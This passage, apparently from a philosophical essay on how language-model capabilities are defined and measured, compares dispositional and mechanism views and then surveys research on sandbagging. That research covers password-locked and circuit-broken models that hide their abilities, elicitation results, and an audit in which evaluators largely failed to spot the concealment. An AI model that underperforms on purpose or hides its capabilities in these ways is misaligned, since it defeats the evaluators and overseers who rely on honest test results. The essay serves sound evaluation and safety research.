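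On this view, every capability must have a causal basis. Some properties of the model must combine with features of the task to cause the success or failure, and a correlation is not enough. If problems with more steps are also longer to read, the evaluator has to vary the number of steps and the length separately to find out which one affects performance. She also has to measure difficulty independently of the results. If she calls a problem hard because models fail it, she cannot explain a failure by saying the problem was hard.

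This requirement does not commit them to any particular mechanism. Lewis notes that fragility may have one causal basis in a glass and another in some other object. On the dispositional view, two models can likewise share a capability even if their weights produce the outputs in different ways.

Voudouris and colleagues also distinguish capabilities, which concern how success varies with a task's demands, from propensities, which concern how behaviour varies with its incentives, such as the user's apparent motives or signs that someone is watching. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. A model must choose the pot with more money from a red one holding $100 and a blue one holding $101. A model with a slight preference for red may choose wrongly although it can easily tell which number is larger. In tests on six families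 of models, the researchers predicted success better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone.

The curve matters most for tasks that nobody can safely test, where Voudouris and colleagues propose to extrapolate from harmless ones. Suppose a model's success at planning harmless chemical syntheses with k steps follows the formula

1 / (1 + e^−(7 − k))

It succeeds about 95% of the time with four steps and 73% with six. For a dangerous synthesis with ten steps, the formula gives a success rate of just under 5%. Even that may be too high for safety, since a user who could make a hundred independent attempts and recognise a good plan would have a better than 99% chance of getting one.

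The estimate is good only if the number of steps affects both kinds of task in the same way and nothing else makes a difference. If the dangerous synthesis calls for specialist knowledge that the harmless ones don't, 5% is too high. If its steps are unusually well documented, 5% may be too low. Voudouris and colleagues say the main scientific challenge for this approach is finding features that the harmless and dangerous tasks share. Even a correct estimate would only describe what the model could do if it attempted the task, and a model trained to refuse may hardly ever attempt it.

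### Which prompts are reasonable

A definition in terms of suitable conditions is only as clear as the word "suitable". If an evaluator says that the model would succeed under normal conditions, with nothing interfering, but can't say what counts as interference, she comes close to saying that the model would succeed unless it failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same worry about defining fragility. Listing every kind of interference is not realistic. Bird points out that nobody could know all the antidotes to all poisons, and an evaluator is in a similar position with the wordings that might make a model fail.

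The opposite danger is that the prompt gives the model the answer. Harding and Sharadin count any function from queries to inputs as a prompting strategy. One such strategy calculates the sum itself and produces the prompt "The answer is 57. What is 23 + 34?" They hope to exclude cases like this because the model is repeating a number, not adding. Whether their test excludes them depends on what the evaluator changes. If she edits only the question, so that it asks for 24 + 34, a model that is repeating still outputs 57, and she can tell that it isn't adding. If she runs the new numbers through the whole strategy, the prompt supplies 58, and the model can output the correct answer by repeating it. So she has to make the supplied answer differ from the correct one, for example by supplying a wrong answer.

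A prompt that supplies a method is a harder case. Suppose a model knows no Welsh but translates a Welsh passage well when the evaluator includes a Welsh grammar and dictionary in the prompt. Its translation changes if the evaluator changes the passage, but not if they reword the request. The model is plainly trying to translate and succeeding, so on Harding and Sharadin's definition it can translate Welsh. Most people would say only that it can translate Welsh with the help of a grammar and dictionary, as they would of a person in that position. A prompt with ten worked examples is less clear still, because the examples may teach the model a rule or only show it which format to use.

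Probably no general rule separates prompts that reveal an ability from prompts that supply it. But when evaluators claim that a model has an ability, they can specify what information the prompt may contain. Such a claim still covers untried prompts, so it goes beyond a report of test results. Evaluators can also give the same prompt to a model that they know lacks the ability. If that model does just as well, the prompt probably supplied most of the ability.

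Even if only prompts that don't reveal the answer count, we still have to decide how many of them must succeed for the model to have the capability. The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a thing has a disposition if it would give the relevant response in a suitable proportion of the possible cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that proportions of infinitely many cases are very hard to compare. A language model accepts only finitely many prompts, so this difficulty doesn't arise. But nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, and if each counted equally, we would have to conclude that every model is incapable of almost everything.

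How much weight each prompt gets has to depend on the purpose of the claim. A company that wants a model to answer customers' questions cares about the prompts its customers are likely to type. An evaluator worried about malware cares about the best prompt an attacker could find, even if it is one in a billion. The two could agree about what the model would output for every prompt and still disagree about whether it "can" write malware, because they would be referring to different regions of its input-output profile.

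### A model that never tries

Harding and Sharadin consider the case where refusal training works perfectly, so that no prompt ever gets a model to try to produce hate speech. They think we would say that the training had removed the ability. But it may still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, in which case by their definition it still has the ability. Their procedure does not help here, because the evaluator would have no attempts to score, just as she would have none from a model that had never learned to write.

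Philosophers know this problem from human cases. In Keith Lehrer's 1968 example, a man would take a red sweet if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose one because the sweets remind him of drops of blood. It seems wrong to say that he is able to take one. Harding and Sharadin borrow a solution from Mandelkern and colleagues (2017): someone is able to do something only if some action is practically available to her and trying that action would typically lead to her doing it. For a language model, they measure how available an action is by the probability of the outputs that would count as performing it. If perfect training makes that probability negligible for every prompt, the model lacks the ability.

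This solution needs a probability threshold, because the usual way of turning scores into probabilities gives every token a nonzero chance, so no output is strictly impossible. The threshold also has to apply separately to each set of conditions. A password-locked model may almost never attempt a task without its password but attempt it nearly every time with it. On the dispositional view, such a model has the ability even if everyone has forgotten the password, because it would still respond to a prompt containing it.

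Under the amended definition, a model that learned a skill no prompt can elicit lacks the ability, and so does a model that never learned it. This may not satisfy someone worried about stolen weights, since a little further training might bring the skill back in the first model but not in the second. A defender of the dispositional view can reply that the models differ in what they could easily become, which is a claim about the models that further training would produce. The reply is consistent, but it means that an evaluator who reports only what a model can do leaves out something the developer needs to know. The definition also does not settle whether altered activations are a suitable condition, which matters because steering might get the first model to try.

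### Capabilities that match on every input

Harding and Sharadin accept that no behavioural test can separate two capabilities that would lead to the same outputs under all conditions. They mention understanding what sentences mean and being sensitive to which words tend to occur together. If models with these two capabilities would give the same reply to every possible prompt, an evaluator cannot tell which capability a model has by changing the input.

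A strict dispositionalist can say that there is then no difference in capability. She can still explain how something can be right for the wrong reasons. Harding and Sharadin describe a man who seems to detect forged Ming vases but is sorting them by condition, which has worked because the forgeries he has seen happen to be the worn ones. He lacks the ability because he would misjudge a worn but genuine vase. If his rule of thumb were right about every possible vase, they think it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries by using it. Similarly, BERT's rules of thumb counted against it because they failed on some sentences.

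Mistakes raise a related problem. Suppose a model answers 456 when someone asks it for 189 + 277, which is 466. It may have tried to add and made an error, or it may have correctly computed some other function that matches addition for nearly all other inputs. Saul Kripke raised this problem about people in 1982, and Handfield and Bird use it against attempts to explain rule-following by dispositions. A person has many dispositions, including dispositions to make errors, and Handfield and Bird ask for a principled reason to think that a particular one fixes which rule she is following.

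The problem affects Harding and Sharadin's definition because that definition relies on the best explanation of an output. At a temperature of zero, a model's answers follow some function exactly, errors included. The explanation that the model is directed at computing that function predicts every answer, so it always predicts at least as well as the explanation that the model is directed at adding. If accurate prediction were all that mattered, the model would never count as having tried to add and failed. An evaluator therefore has to prefer explanations that are simple, or that mention tasks people recognise, and she needs a reason for that preference that does not depend on the verdict she wants.

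One possible reason to prefer the simpler explanation is that it describes what happens inside the model. Handfield and Bird discuss a pocket calculator whose processor could add numbers of any length, although its display and memory are limited to ten digits. They argue that anyone who says the calculator follows the rule for addition, and that the display and memory get in the way, still needs a reason for giving the processor priority over the processor and memory together. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the best explanation of a model's output may depend on the intermediate steps of its computation, which evaluators would have to examine directly. If so, two models with the same input-output profile could differ in what they can do.

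## The view that a capability depends on how the model works inside

The claim that a capability depends on a model's internals has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that if a model would succeed at a task, something inside it must make that so. A defender of the dispositional view can accept this and still hold that two models have the same capability if they would give the same outputs. The stronger version, the mechanism view, is that having a capability is partly a matter of producing the outputs by the right kind of process.

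### Something has to make the claim true

In the late 1950s, C. B. Martin taught his fellow philosopher D. M. Armstrong to ask what makes a claim about an unrealised possibility true, as Armstrong recounts in *Truth and Truthmakers*. Martin had in mind the phenomenalists, who held that physical objects consist of sense impressions. They said that a table in an empty room exists because someone would see it if they looked. Martin asked what made that conditional true if, as they believed, the world contained only the impressions people actually had.

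Armstrong puts the same question to Ryle. A person may hold a belief all his life without showing it, and Ryle would say that the person would have shown it in suitable circumstances. But Ryle did not say what about the person made this true. If nothing has to make it true, it is hard to see what would stop two copies of the same weights, neither ever run, from differing in whether they can translate Welsh. Armstrong thinks the question will very likely lead us to identify a belief with an inner state, though he doesn't regard the argument as conclusive. Ryle could reply that some conditionals are true without anything making them true, but Dummett would have rejected that reply too.

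On Armstrong's view, whatever makes a claim true must guarantee its truth. By this standard, a model's weights alone don't make it true that the model would translate a passage correctly, because another architecture might use the same numbers in a different calculation. The weights and the rules for running them together guarantee it. Armstrong likewise thinks that an inner state makes a claim about a disposition true only together with the laws of nature.

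Prior, Pargetter and Jackson supported the weaker claim with a different argument in *Three theses about dispositions* (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their argument, in which someone knocks an object in a deterministic world, where earlier conditions settle everything that happens. If those conditions settle that the object won't break, it isn't fragile. If they settle that it will, some earlier condition was enough to cause the breaking, so a fragile object must have a causal basis. For dispositions that involve chance, the basis only has to be enough to cause the relevant chance, which fits a model that samples its outputs at random.

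The argument leaves open whether a disposition could be its own basis. Some philosophers think an electron's charge is its own basis, because an electron seems to have no parts whose arrangement could explain its dispositions. We can discuss language models without settling this question, because the numbers and arithmetic that produce a translation are plainly different from the ability to translate.

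Prior and her colleagues also argued that dispositions are distinct from their bases. Some things are fragile because of their irregular atomic structure, and others because of weak bonds between their molecules. If fragility were identical with each of these properties, the two properties would be identical with each other, which they are not. Prior and Jackson later held that being fragile is having some property or other that plays the right causal role. Applied to models, this means that having a capability is having some internals or other that would produce success. Armstrong identified a disposition with its basis, but he picked out the basis by what it causes. Neither account gives any reason to say that a model lacks a capability because its internals are of the wrong kind.

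The weaker claim still matters for explanation. Saying that a model solved a problem because it can solve such problems explains very little. Molière mocked this kind of explanation in his joke, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive virtue". To explain the model's success, an evaluator has to describe its internal workings, even if a model that worked differently inside could have the same capability.

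### Block's lookup machine

The standard argument that process matters in itself comes from the American philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block defends psychologism, the view that two systems could be exactly alike in what they do and what they would do, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all, because they process information differently. By "intelligent" he means able to think or reason, not cleverer than average.

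He argues against defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He makes the definition as strong as possible. It does not depend on whether a human judge is easily fooled, and it allows for an intelligent being who is paralysed or chooses to act stupid, since such a being still has the capacity.

Block then imagines programmers who list every conversation that a person could type in an hour and in which one party's contributions all make sense. They might write that party's replies as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The list is finite because a typist can produce only finitely many strings of letters in an hour. The machine stores the list and works as follows.

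1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.
4. They continue in this way until the hour is up.

The machine can reply sensibly to anything, so the definition counts it as intelligent. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block concludes that being able to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

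By Block's deliberately rough estimate, the list would contain about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Daniel Dennett suggested adding to the definition of intelligence that the system must avoid exponential growth in the amount it has to search. Block answers that this condition concerns internal processing, so Dennett concedes his point by adding it.

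Block argues that the machine is unintelligent because its processing is so simple, not because people wrote its lines. On his view, the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into being by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. So an evaluator who follows Block should not object to a memorised answer merely because a human wrote it first.

### Whether a complete table can do the task

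Block's argument is often useful to people who think that capabilities depend on mechanisms, but it doesn't directly support that view. One of its premises is that the machine has the capacity to reply sensibly. If it lacked that capacity, the definition would correctly count it as unintelligent, and the counterexample would fail. The argument therefore separates intelligence from a capability, which it assumes a lookup table can have.

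Block uses causal facts to decide which system has a capacity. A two-way radio with an intelligent person at the other end also gives sensible replies, but he denies that the radio has the capacity to give them, because the person has to hear each question, whereas the lookup machine's programmers never hear any. He also describes a man, Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The dispositional view doesn't need to look inside Jones's head to conclude that he lacks the capacity for brilliant chess, because he would play badly if one of the grandmasters left. The lookup machine doesn't depend on anyone else in this way.

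Block's account of capacities also involves internal states. A disposition, as a first approximation, is a list of what a system would do in response to each input. A capacity is a list of what it would do given each input and a suitable internal state, such as wanting to answer. On this account, a model that refuses every request could still have a capacity that a change in its activations would bring out. But the account needs some limit on which internal changes count. Block points out that surgeons might have given Jimmy Carter a womb, but it does not follow that the actual Jimmy Carter has the capacity to bear children.

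Suppose a table lists the sum of every pair of whole numbers of up to 12 digits. Anyone who needs one of these sums can look it up, and the table passes Harding and Sharadin's test for attempts, since its answer changes when a number changes and stays the same when only irrelevant wording changes. But few people would say that a printed table of logarithms calculates logarithms. The disagreement over whether the table of sums can add seems to come from the word "add", which can mean giving the sum or working it out. The table gives the sum without working it out. Once an evaluator has said which meaning she intends, nothing about the table's abilities remains in dispute.

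The reply that a complete table can do the task is therefore right when the task is just to produce certain outputs, but it fails when the task is to produce them in a certain way. "Reason", "work out" and "understand" at least sometimes refer to tasks of this second kind.

A real model could hold a complete table only for a small task. The sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 fit into 10 kilobytes. The sums of all pairs of numbers of up to 12 digits would take about 4 × 10²⁵ bits, but a model with a trillion 16-bit weights has only 1.6 × 10¹³. Using the patterns in the table would compress it, but enough compression would turn it into a method of adding. Behaviour can provide evidence of how a model adds. Even if a model had memorised a trillion of the 10²⁴ sums, a randomly chosen sum would have a one in a trillion chance of being among them, so a run of correct answers to random questions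 would almost rule out simple recall.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, accordingly deny that language models are literally like Block's machine. Models memorise some of their training text word for word, but they can memorise only a limited amount, and they produce text that does not appear in the training data. A more careful sceptic holds that models succeed mostly on cases similar to those in their training and fail on the rest. Millière and Buckner take this worry seriously, because small changes in the wording of a task can make a model's performance collapse. They also warn against inferring, from the fact that a model was first trained to predict tokens, that predicting tokens is all it does, because we cannot tell from the training goal which process the model ended up with.

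### A model that adds up to twelve digits

Suppose a model adds correctly when both numbers have at most 12 digits. With longer numbers, it uses only the last 12 digits of each, so it answers 7 when asked for 1,000,000,000,005 + 2. One could describe it as an adder with a limited range, or as a perfect calculator of a different function, which adds only the last 12 digits of each number. Both descriptions fit every answer it would ever give, so one cannot choose between them from its inputs and outputs alone.

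Kripke raised this problem about people in a book on Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* describes someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57. Everything she has done fits addition, but it also fits a function called quaddition, which gives the sum of two numbers if both are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition. Her dispositions do not obviously help, because they are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them.

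The sceptic is also asking what would make an answer correct. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, we ordinarily think that what someone meant by a word in the past determines how she ought to use it now. We could predict her answer from a disposition to answer 5, but we couldn't tell from it whether that answer would be a mistake.

Kripke denied that looking at a machine shows which program it is running. As the philosopher Edward Feser explains in *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012), if an adding machine gives 5 as its next answer, one can say that it has malfunctioned, but whether it has depends on which program it is running. The same problem arises for a language model, whose weights are also finite and so contain no list of the correct answers to all sums.

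The weights do contain something relevant, though. Two models could have the same profile, both ignoring everything before the last 12 digits, but work differently inside. One has a single circuit that adds a pair of digits and a carry, which the model applies to each pair in turn. A separate part copies the digits from the prompt and drops any before the last 12. The other model has 12 separate circuits, one for each place. If someone repaired the copying part of the first model, it would add numbers as long as its input allowed, whereas the second has no such part to repair.

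This difference does not depend on a guess about the circuit, because a researcher could check every case. The circuit's input is two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. If the circuit handles them all correctly, and the right digits reach it in the right order, the rules of arithmetic guarantee the correct answer for numbers of any length.

The sceptic can reply that calling the change a "repair" assumes that the model is an adder, since only then is the copying part a defect. If the model computes the sum of the last 12 digits, the copying part is doing what that function requires. Block discusses a similar argument, that people, unlike his machine, could keep talking sensibly for ever if we ignored boredom, death and limits of memory. He accepts that this is probably true, but points out that to state it we have to distinguish the parts of the mind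 that process language from those that merely get in the way. He adds that there may be no such division, since memory might be bound up with language processing. Similarly, a network might have no separate copying part, and then it would be unclear what "the same model without its limits" meant.

People usually settle the question for a pocket calculator by asking what its designers intended. A language model's developers chose the arithmetic it runs on, so they can say that a chip has malfunctioned if it multiplies two weights wrongly. But nobody designed the model's method of adding, which developed during training. Appealing to the training text brings back the original problem, because it contained only finitely many sums. If none of them had more than 12 digits, they fit both functions.

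Most capability claims don't require knowing which function the model is computing. Kripke's sceptic asks which rule a person is following because that rule is supposed to determine whether the person's answer is right. An evaluator can supply her own standard. She wants sums, so 7 is a wrong answer whatever function the model is computing, and she can report that the model gives correct sums up to 12 digits and wrong ones beyond that. The weights also determine what each model would do after a fully specified change, such as replacing the copying part with one that keeps every digit. But they don't by themselves determine whether that change would remove an obstacle to an ability the model already has or give it a new ability.

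The question is harder to avoid on Harding and Sharadin's analysis, because an evaluator who uses it has to decide whether 7 is a failed attempt at adding or a success at something else. If the model has the reusable circuit, she has some reason to call 7 a failed attempt, because the circuit explains why a small change would yield correct sums of any length. That reason concerns which description is more useful for predicting how an altered model would behave, and it may not satisfy the sceptic.

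### One capability, many mechanisms

The usual objection to the mechanism view is that it is too narrow. Block himself describes Martians who behave just like us, trade with us and write for our journals. Psychologists on both planets then discover that Martian and human minds work quite differently. The differences might be like that between a machine that draws inferences by applying rules directly to English sentences and one that first translates each sentence into a logical notation. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from many such differences that the Martians are not intelligent.

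Block answers that the mechanism view only needs to rule some processes out. It can deny that a lookup table reasons without saying that everything that reasons does so in the same way. This meets the objection but leaves the view with little content. Block thinks that his machine's processing lacks "richness", which may have something to do with applying abstract principles, but he wishes he could say more. He also describes a computer that imitates someone by calculating the path of every particle in her body. Its processing is complex, but he thinks that it isn't intelligent either, though he concedes that his argument for this is incomplete. He doubts that the unintelligent devices that could pass a conversation test share any interesting kind of processing. An evaluator with a full description of a model's circuits therefore couldn't use Block's account to determine which circuits were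 good enough.

Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that AI developers have learned to build systems that match a capable system's outputs under benchmark conditions without having the mechanisms those outputs call for. On his criterion, a benchmark is invalid if a system without the target mechanism can pass it, or if the benchmark cannot uniquely identify a system that has the mechanism. This criterion is too strict if a capability can have several mechanisms, because a good test of inference should pass both humans and Martians even if they infer in different ways.

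Much of what Kalaitzidis says also fits the dispositional view. He expects the systems he criticises to fail outside benchmark conditions, and he says his method should be rejected if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions just as well. Two systems that behave differently in new conditions have different dispositional profiles. His case is stronger where the capability is itself a process. He discusses a proposal for "autonomous learning", and on one theory he considers, learning means correcting errors in real time through feedback from the environment. A system with fixed weights and no such feedback loop would not be learning in that sense, however well it scored.

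Voudouris and colleagues accept the weaker claim but don't rely on the stronger one, because their curves of success against difficulty can be the same for models that work differently. People treated fragility in the same way, since they knew that glass breaks more easily than oak long before anyone knew about molecular bonds.

### Whether behaviour has to come first

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, go further and argue that researchers cannot properly interpret a model's internals unless they start from its behaviour in many settings. They focus mainly on whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Researchers often look for an internal state that does what a belief is supposed to do, such as tracking the truth and guiding outputs. But a person's actions can also be guided by a claim she accepts for practical purposes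 without believing it, as a lawyer might accept that her client is innocent. Telling belief from acceptance requires changing what is at stake and seeing whether the person still relies on the claim. Friedman and Duede doubt that current methods of reading a model's activations are fine-grained enough to distinguish the two.

They borrow an analogy from a 2017 paper by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues. Nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. One has to see birds flapping their wings before one can ask what feathers contribute. Research on weakly electric fish gives a more detailed example. These fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field, and researchers had studied their nervous systems with signals that covered the whole fish. They did not realise that prey produces signals over a small area until they watched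 the fish catch it. Testing with such signals led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

This is good advice about method, but it doesn't settle what makes a capability claim true. Feathers help a bird fly, even though we had to see flight before we could understand them. A defender of the mechanism view can say the same about circuits. The fish example also shows that behaviour and internals can be studied together, and Friedman and Duede do not suggest that researchers stop looking inside models.

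A stronger argument, close to theirs, is that the mechanism view can't describe the right kind of process entirely in terms of weights and activations. A researcher calls part of a network an addition circuit because of what it contributes to answers about sums. If the same part also helped to produce rhymes, the label would be at best incomplete. A description of the process therefore has to include what it does across a range of inputs, which is part of the profile. This does not refute the mechanism view, because two models might share a whole profile and still differ in which parts produce which outputs.

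Friedman and Duede recommend severe tests for capabilities. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail it. They apply this standard to claims that a model lacks a capability, which must be tested in a setting where the model would almost certainly show the capability if it had it. They accept that the result may hold only in that setting, and that evaluators cannot simply assume the model will behave the same way elsewhere.

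### Claims that depend on the process

The mechanism view matters most for claims about understanding and reasoning. Suppose two models would give the same replies to every question about a contract, but one of them looks up the replies in a table. Someone who says that both understand the contract is either using "understand" to mean a pattern of replies or overlooking what the table does. Whatever we mean by "understand", the ability to report truthfully how one reached an answer seems to depend on the process. If both models write that they compared clause 4 with clause 9, the report is false of the model that uses the table and may be true of the other. The two models have the same profile, so the profile does not fix whether a model can report accurately on its own working. Friedman and Duede mention that such reports from language models are often misleading.

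Whether the profile settles how a model generalises to new cases depends on what "new" means. If the cases are ones that no evaluator has tried, the profile includes the model's answers, and the internals are useful as evidence of what those answers are. If the cases are unlike anything in the training data, the profile still includes the answers, but whether a correct one counts as generalisation depends partly on what the model saw in training. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues (2025) in which models trained only on text where each verb stood next to its subject still chose the right verb form when many words separated the two. Someone who saw only the outputs could not have known that the models had generalised beyond their training text.

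The internals matter in a more basic way for inputs that the model cannot receive at all. A model's profile has no entry for a document longer than its maximum input. A claim about how the model would handle such a document if a developer raised the limit is about an altered model. Models with the same profile may differ in how they would work after that change, as the two 12-digit adders do.

By contrast, whether a model can produce a harmful output is a question only about its outputs. A working recipe for a nerve agent is equally dangerous whether the model recalled it from a chemistry textbook, worked it out from general principles or found it in a table like the one Block describes. A regulator may want to know which, because a model that relies on recall will probably fail when someone asks for a compound that no textbook covers. But that failure would also show up in the model's outputs,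 and a table that included the new compound would be as dangerous as a chemist who could work out the recipe.

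## Whether models with the same test record can differ in capability

Evaluators who want to know whether a model can produce a harmful output see only a small part of its input-output profile. The two adding models that give different answers to 100 + 7 illustrate why this matters, but they are imaginary. Showing that real models with the same test record differ in capability is harder, because an evaluator who can't get a model to do a task usually has no other way of finding out whether it could. Some researchers have avoided this problem by hiding an ability in a model, so that they know it is there and can check which methods bring it out.

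### Models with a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced the password-locked model in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained a capable model to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers when it did not.

They say that a model exhibits a capability if it does well on representative inputs, and possesses it if it would do well given some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. A capability is hidden from someone who knows no prompt that brings it out. This is a version of the dispositional view. Whether a capability is hidden depends on the person, so the same capability can be hidden from an auditor but not from whoever chose the password.

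The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining what was wrong with a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a large test set. Prompting without the password had very little effect. Worked examples, simple jailbreaks and guesses at the password made no difference unless the prompt contained something very close to the real password.

Fine-tuning worked much better. On tasks with long answers, training the locked model on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorise. Training on one branch of mathematics usually unlocked the others, even when each branch had its own password.

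Code critiques were an exception. However many reference critiques the team trained it on, the model never did as well without the password as with it. Its hidden skill came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and had made it better than imitating the reference critiques could. Training it on samples of the hidden critiques instead nearly closed the gap, but an auditor would not have those samples.

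Greenblatt and colleagues also trained locked models on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model. The locked models became better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their hidden level. The researchers point out that this result weakens the conclusions one can draw from an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

Reinforcement learning is an alternative when nobody can write good demonstrations but someone can recognise a good answer. It often recovered most of the hidden performance, but only when the locked model sometimes produced a good answer for the training to reward. When the team replaced the weak model with one that output random tokens, reinforcement learning did not unlock the model. Without its password, a model locked this way looks much like Harding and Sharadin's UNIFORM.

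### Stronger locks

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made password-locked models harder to unlock by adding circuit-breaking, which is further training that disrupts the model's activations when the password is missing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that Hofstätter and colleagues could elicit hidden abilities with prompting and fine-tuning, but not with the usual additive steering. For writing code, only fine-tuning worked.

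Later tests on the same kinds of model gave a different ranking. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on four models from the Elicitation Game. These included prefilling (writing the first words of the model's reply for it) and noise injection (adding small random numbers to the weights in the hope of disrupting whatever suppresses the right answers). The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A chat model here is a base model trained further to follow instructions.

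| Method | Password-locked base model | Password-locked chat model | Circuit-broken base model | Circuit-broken chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Noise injection | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Prompting did much better than fine-tuning on both password-locked models, the reverse of what Greenblatt and colleagues found. An evaluator who tried only worked examples on the circuit-broken base model would have reported a score of 27%, but the model reached 61% with prefilling.

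By contrast, Le and colleagues found that fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance on eleven password-locked models they had built, while noise recovered at most 3%. (A figure above 100% means that the trained model did better than it had with the password.) The best method therefore seems to depend on the model, the task and the details of the training, so an evaluator can't count on choosing the right one.

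Le and colleagues then added circuit-breaking to their own password-locked models. With the password, accuracy stayed within 4 percentage points of the original ceiling. Without it, fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the gap, and a form of steering that had worked on plain password locks recovered nothing. An auditor who saw all these methods fail would have been wrong to conclude that the model lacked the ability.

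Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, studied models that look for security flaws in code but withhold the hard ones, reporting only the kinds that a weaker overseer would usually find too. The original model, which had no lock, reported 71% of the hard flaws. A password-locked version reported 0.7% when given a plain request without the password. Sixty-four steps of training on unrelated chat raised the locked model's score to 31%. The same training lowered the original model's score to 32%, so the lock had almost no effect by then.

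Training on a weak overseer's answers could still elicit this model's ability to report hard flaws. After two steps of this training, the model reported 61% of them, though the overseer found only 8%.

Finke and colleagues also trained a more robust model, which reported 3% of the hard flaws after 64 steps of chat training and no more than 14% at any point up to 384 steps. At 512 steps the lock failed and the figure rose to 40%. Further training made the model's output incoherent. An evaluator who stopped at 384 steps would have had a long record of failures from a model that could do the task.

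The model's reasoning was direct evidence that it could find the hard flaws. It wrote this reasoning before each answer, where the overseer couldn't see it, and named the hard flaws there about as often as the original model did in its own reasoning. So a test record depends partly on which outputs the evaluator reads. Someone who read only the final answers would have recorded a failure on runs that someone who read the reasoning would have counted as successes.

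### An audit of five models

In all these experiments, the researchers knew that the model had a lock, but evaluators usually don't know whether a model has one. Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, with partners from FAR.AI and Anthropic, studied this harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). A model sandbags when it conceals what it can do by underperforming. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to work out which.

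Cedar, one of the sandbagging models, had 70 billion weights, but the red team had trained it to imitate a model with 8 billion weights unless its prompt contained a password. Yew, one of the harmless models, was a copy of that smaller model with extra layers that did nothing. The game therefore included two real models that behaved similarly in ordinary tests but had very different abilities.

One question was how many musical instruments were in a list that included five trombones. With the password, Cedar correctly answered 11. Without it, Cedar counted the trombones as one instrument and answered 8. The smaller model made the same mistake with the trombones and answered 6. So the imitation was not exact, but nothing about Cedar's error suggests it could have done better.

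In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. A classification counted as correct if the team was at least 90% confident that a sandbagging model was sandbagging, or at most 50% confident that a harmless one was.

| Model | What it was | Confidence in sandbagging, phase one | Confidence in sandbagging, phase two |
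|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its one correct verdict in that phase was partly luck. The team was 92% confident that Oak was sandbagging on a set of reasoning puzzles, where it was not, and 75% confident that it was sandbagging on the hacking exercises, where it was. The scoring rule probably led the team to exaggerate its confidence, but it doesn't explain why the team trusted Cedar.

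Prompting was misleading because it also raised harmless models' scores, sometimes even when the prompts had nothing to do with the task. Yew gained more from the team's prompts than Cedar did. The team also suspected Yew because they expected the five models to be better than the small reference model. When Yew repeated commands that had already failed, it seemed to be failing deliberately, but it was a weak model.

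The blue team's probes gave better evidence. These were simple classifiers that took a model's activations as input and were trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements. Their scores were clearly higher on Cedar than on the reference model, and analysis after the game showed that the scores fell when Cedar received its password. But the red team had also trained Baobab and Oak to overuse double negatives, which caused false alarms. On Oak, the probes indicated no more deception when it was sandbagging than when it had its password. The blue team did not know how far to trust the probes and gave them little weight.

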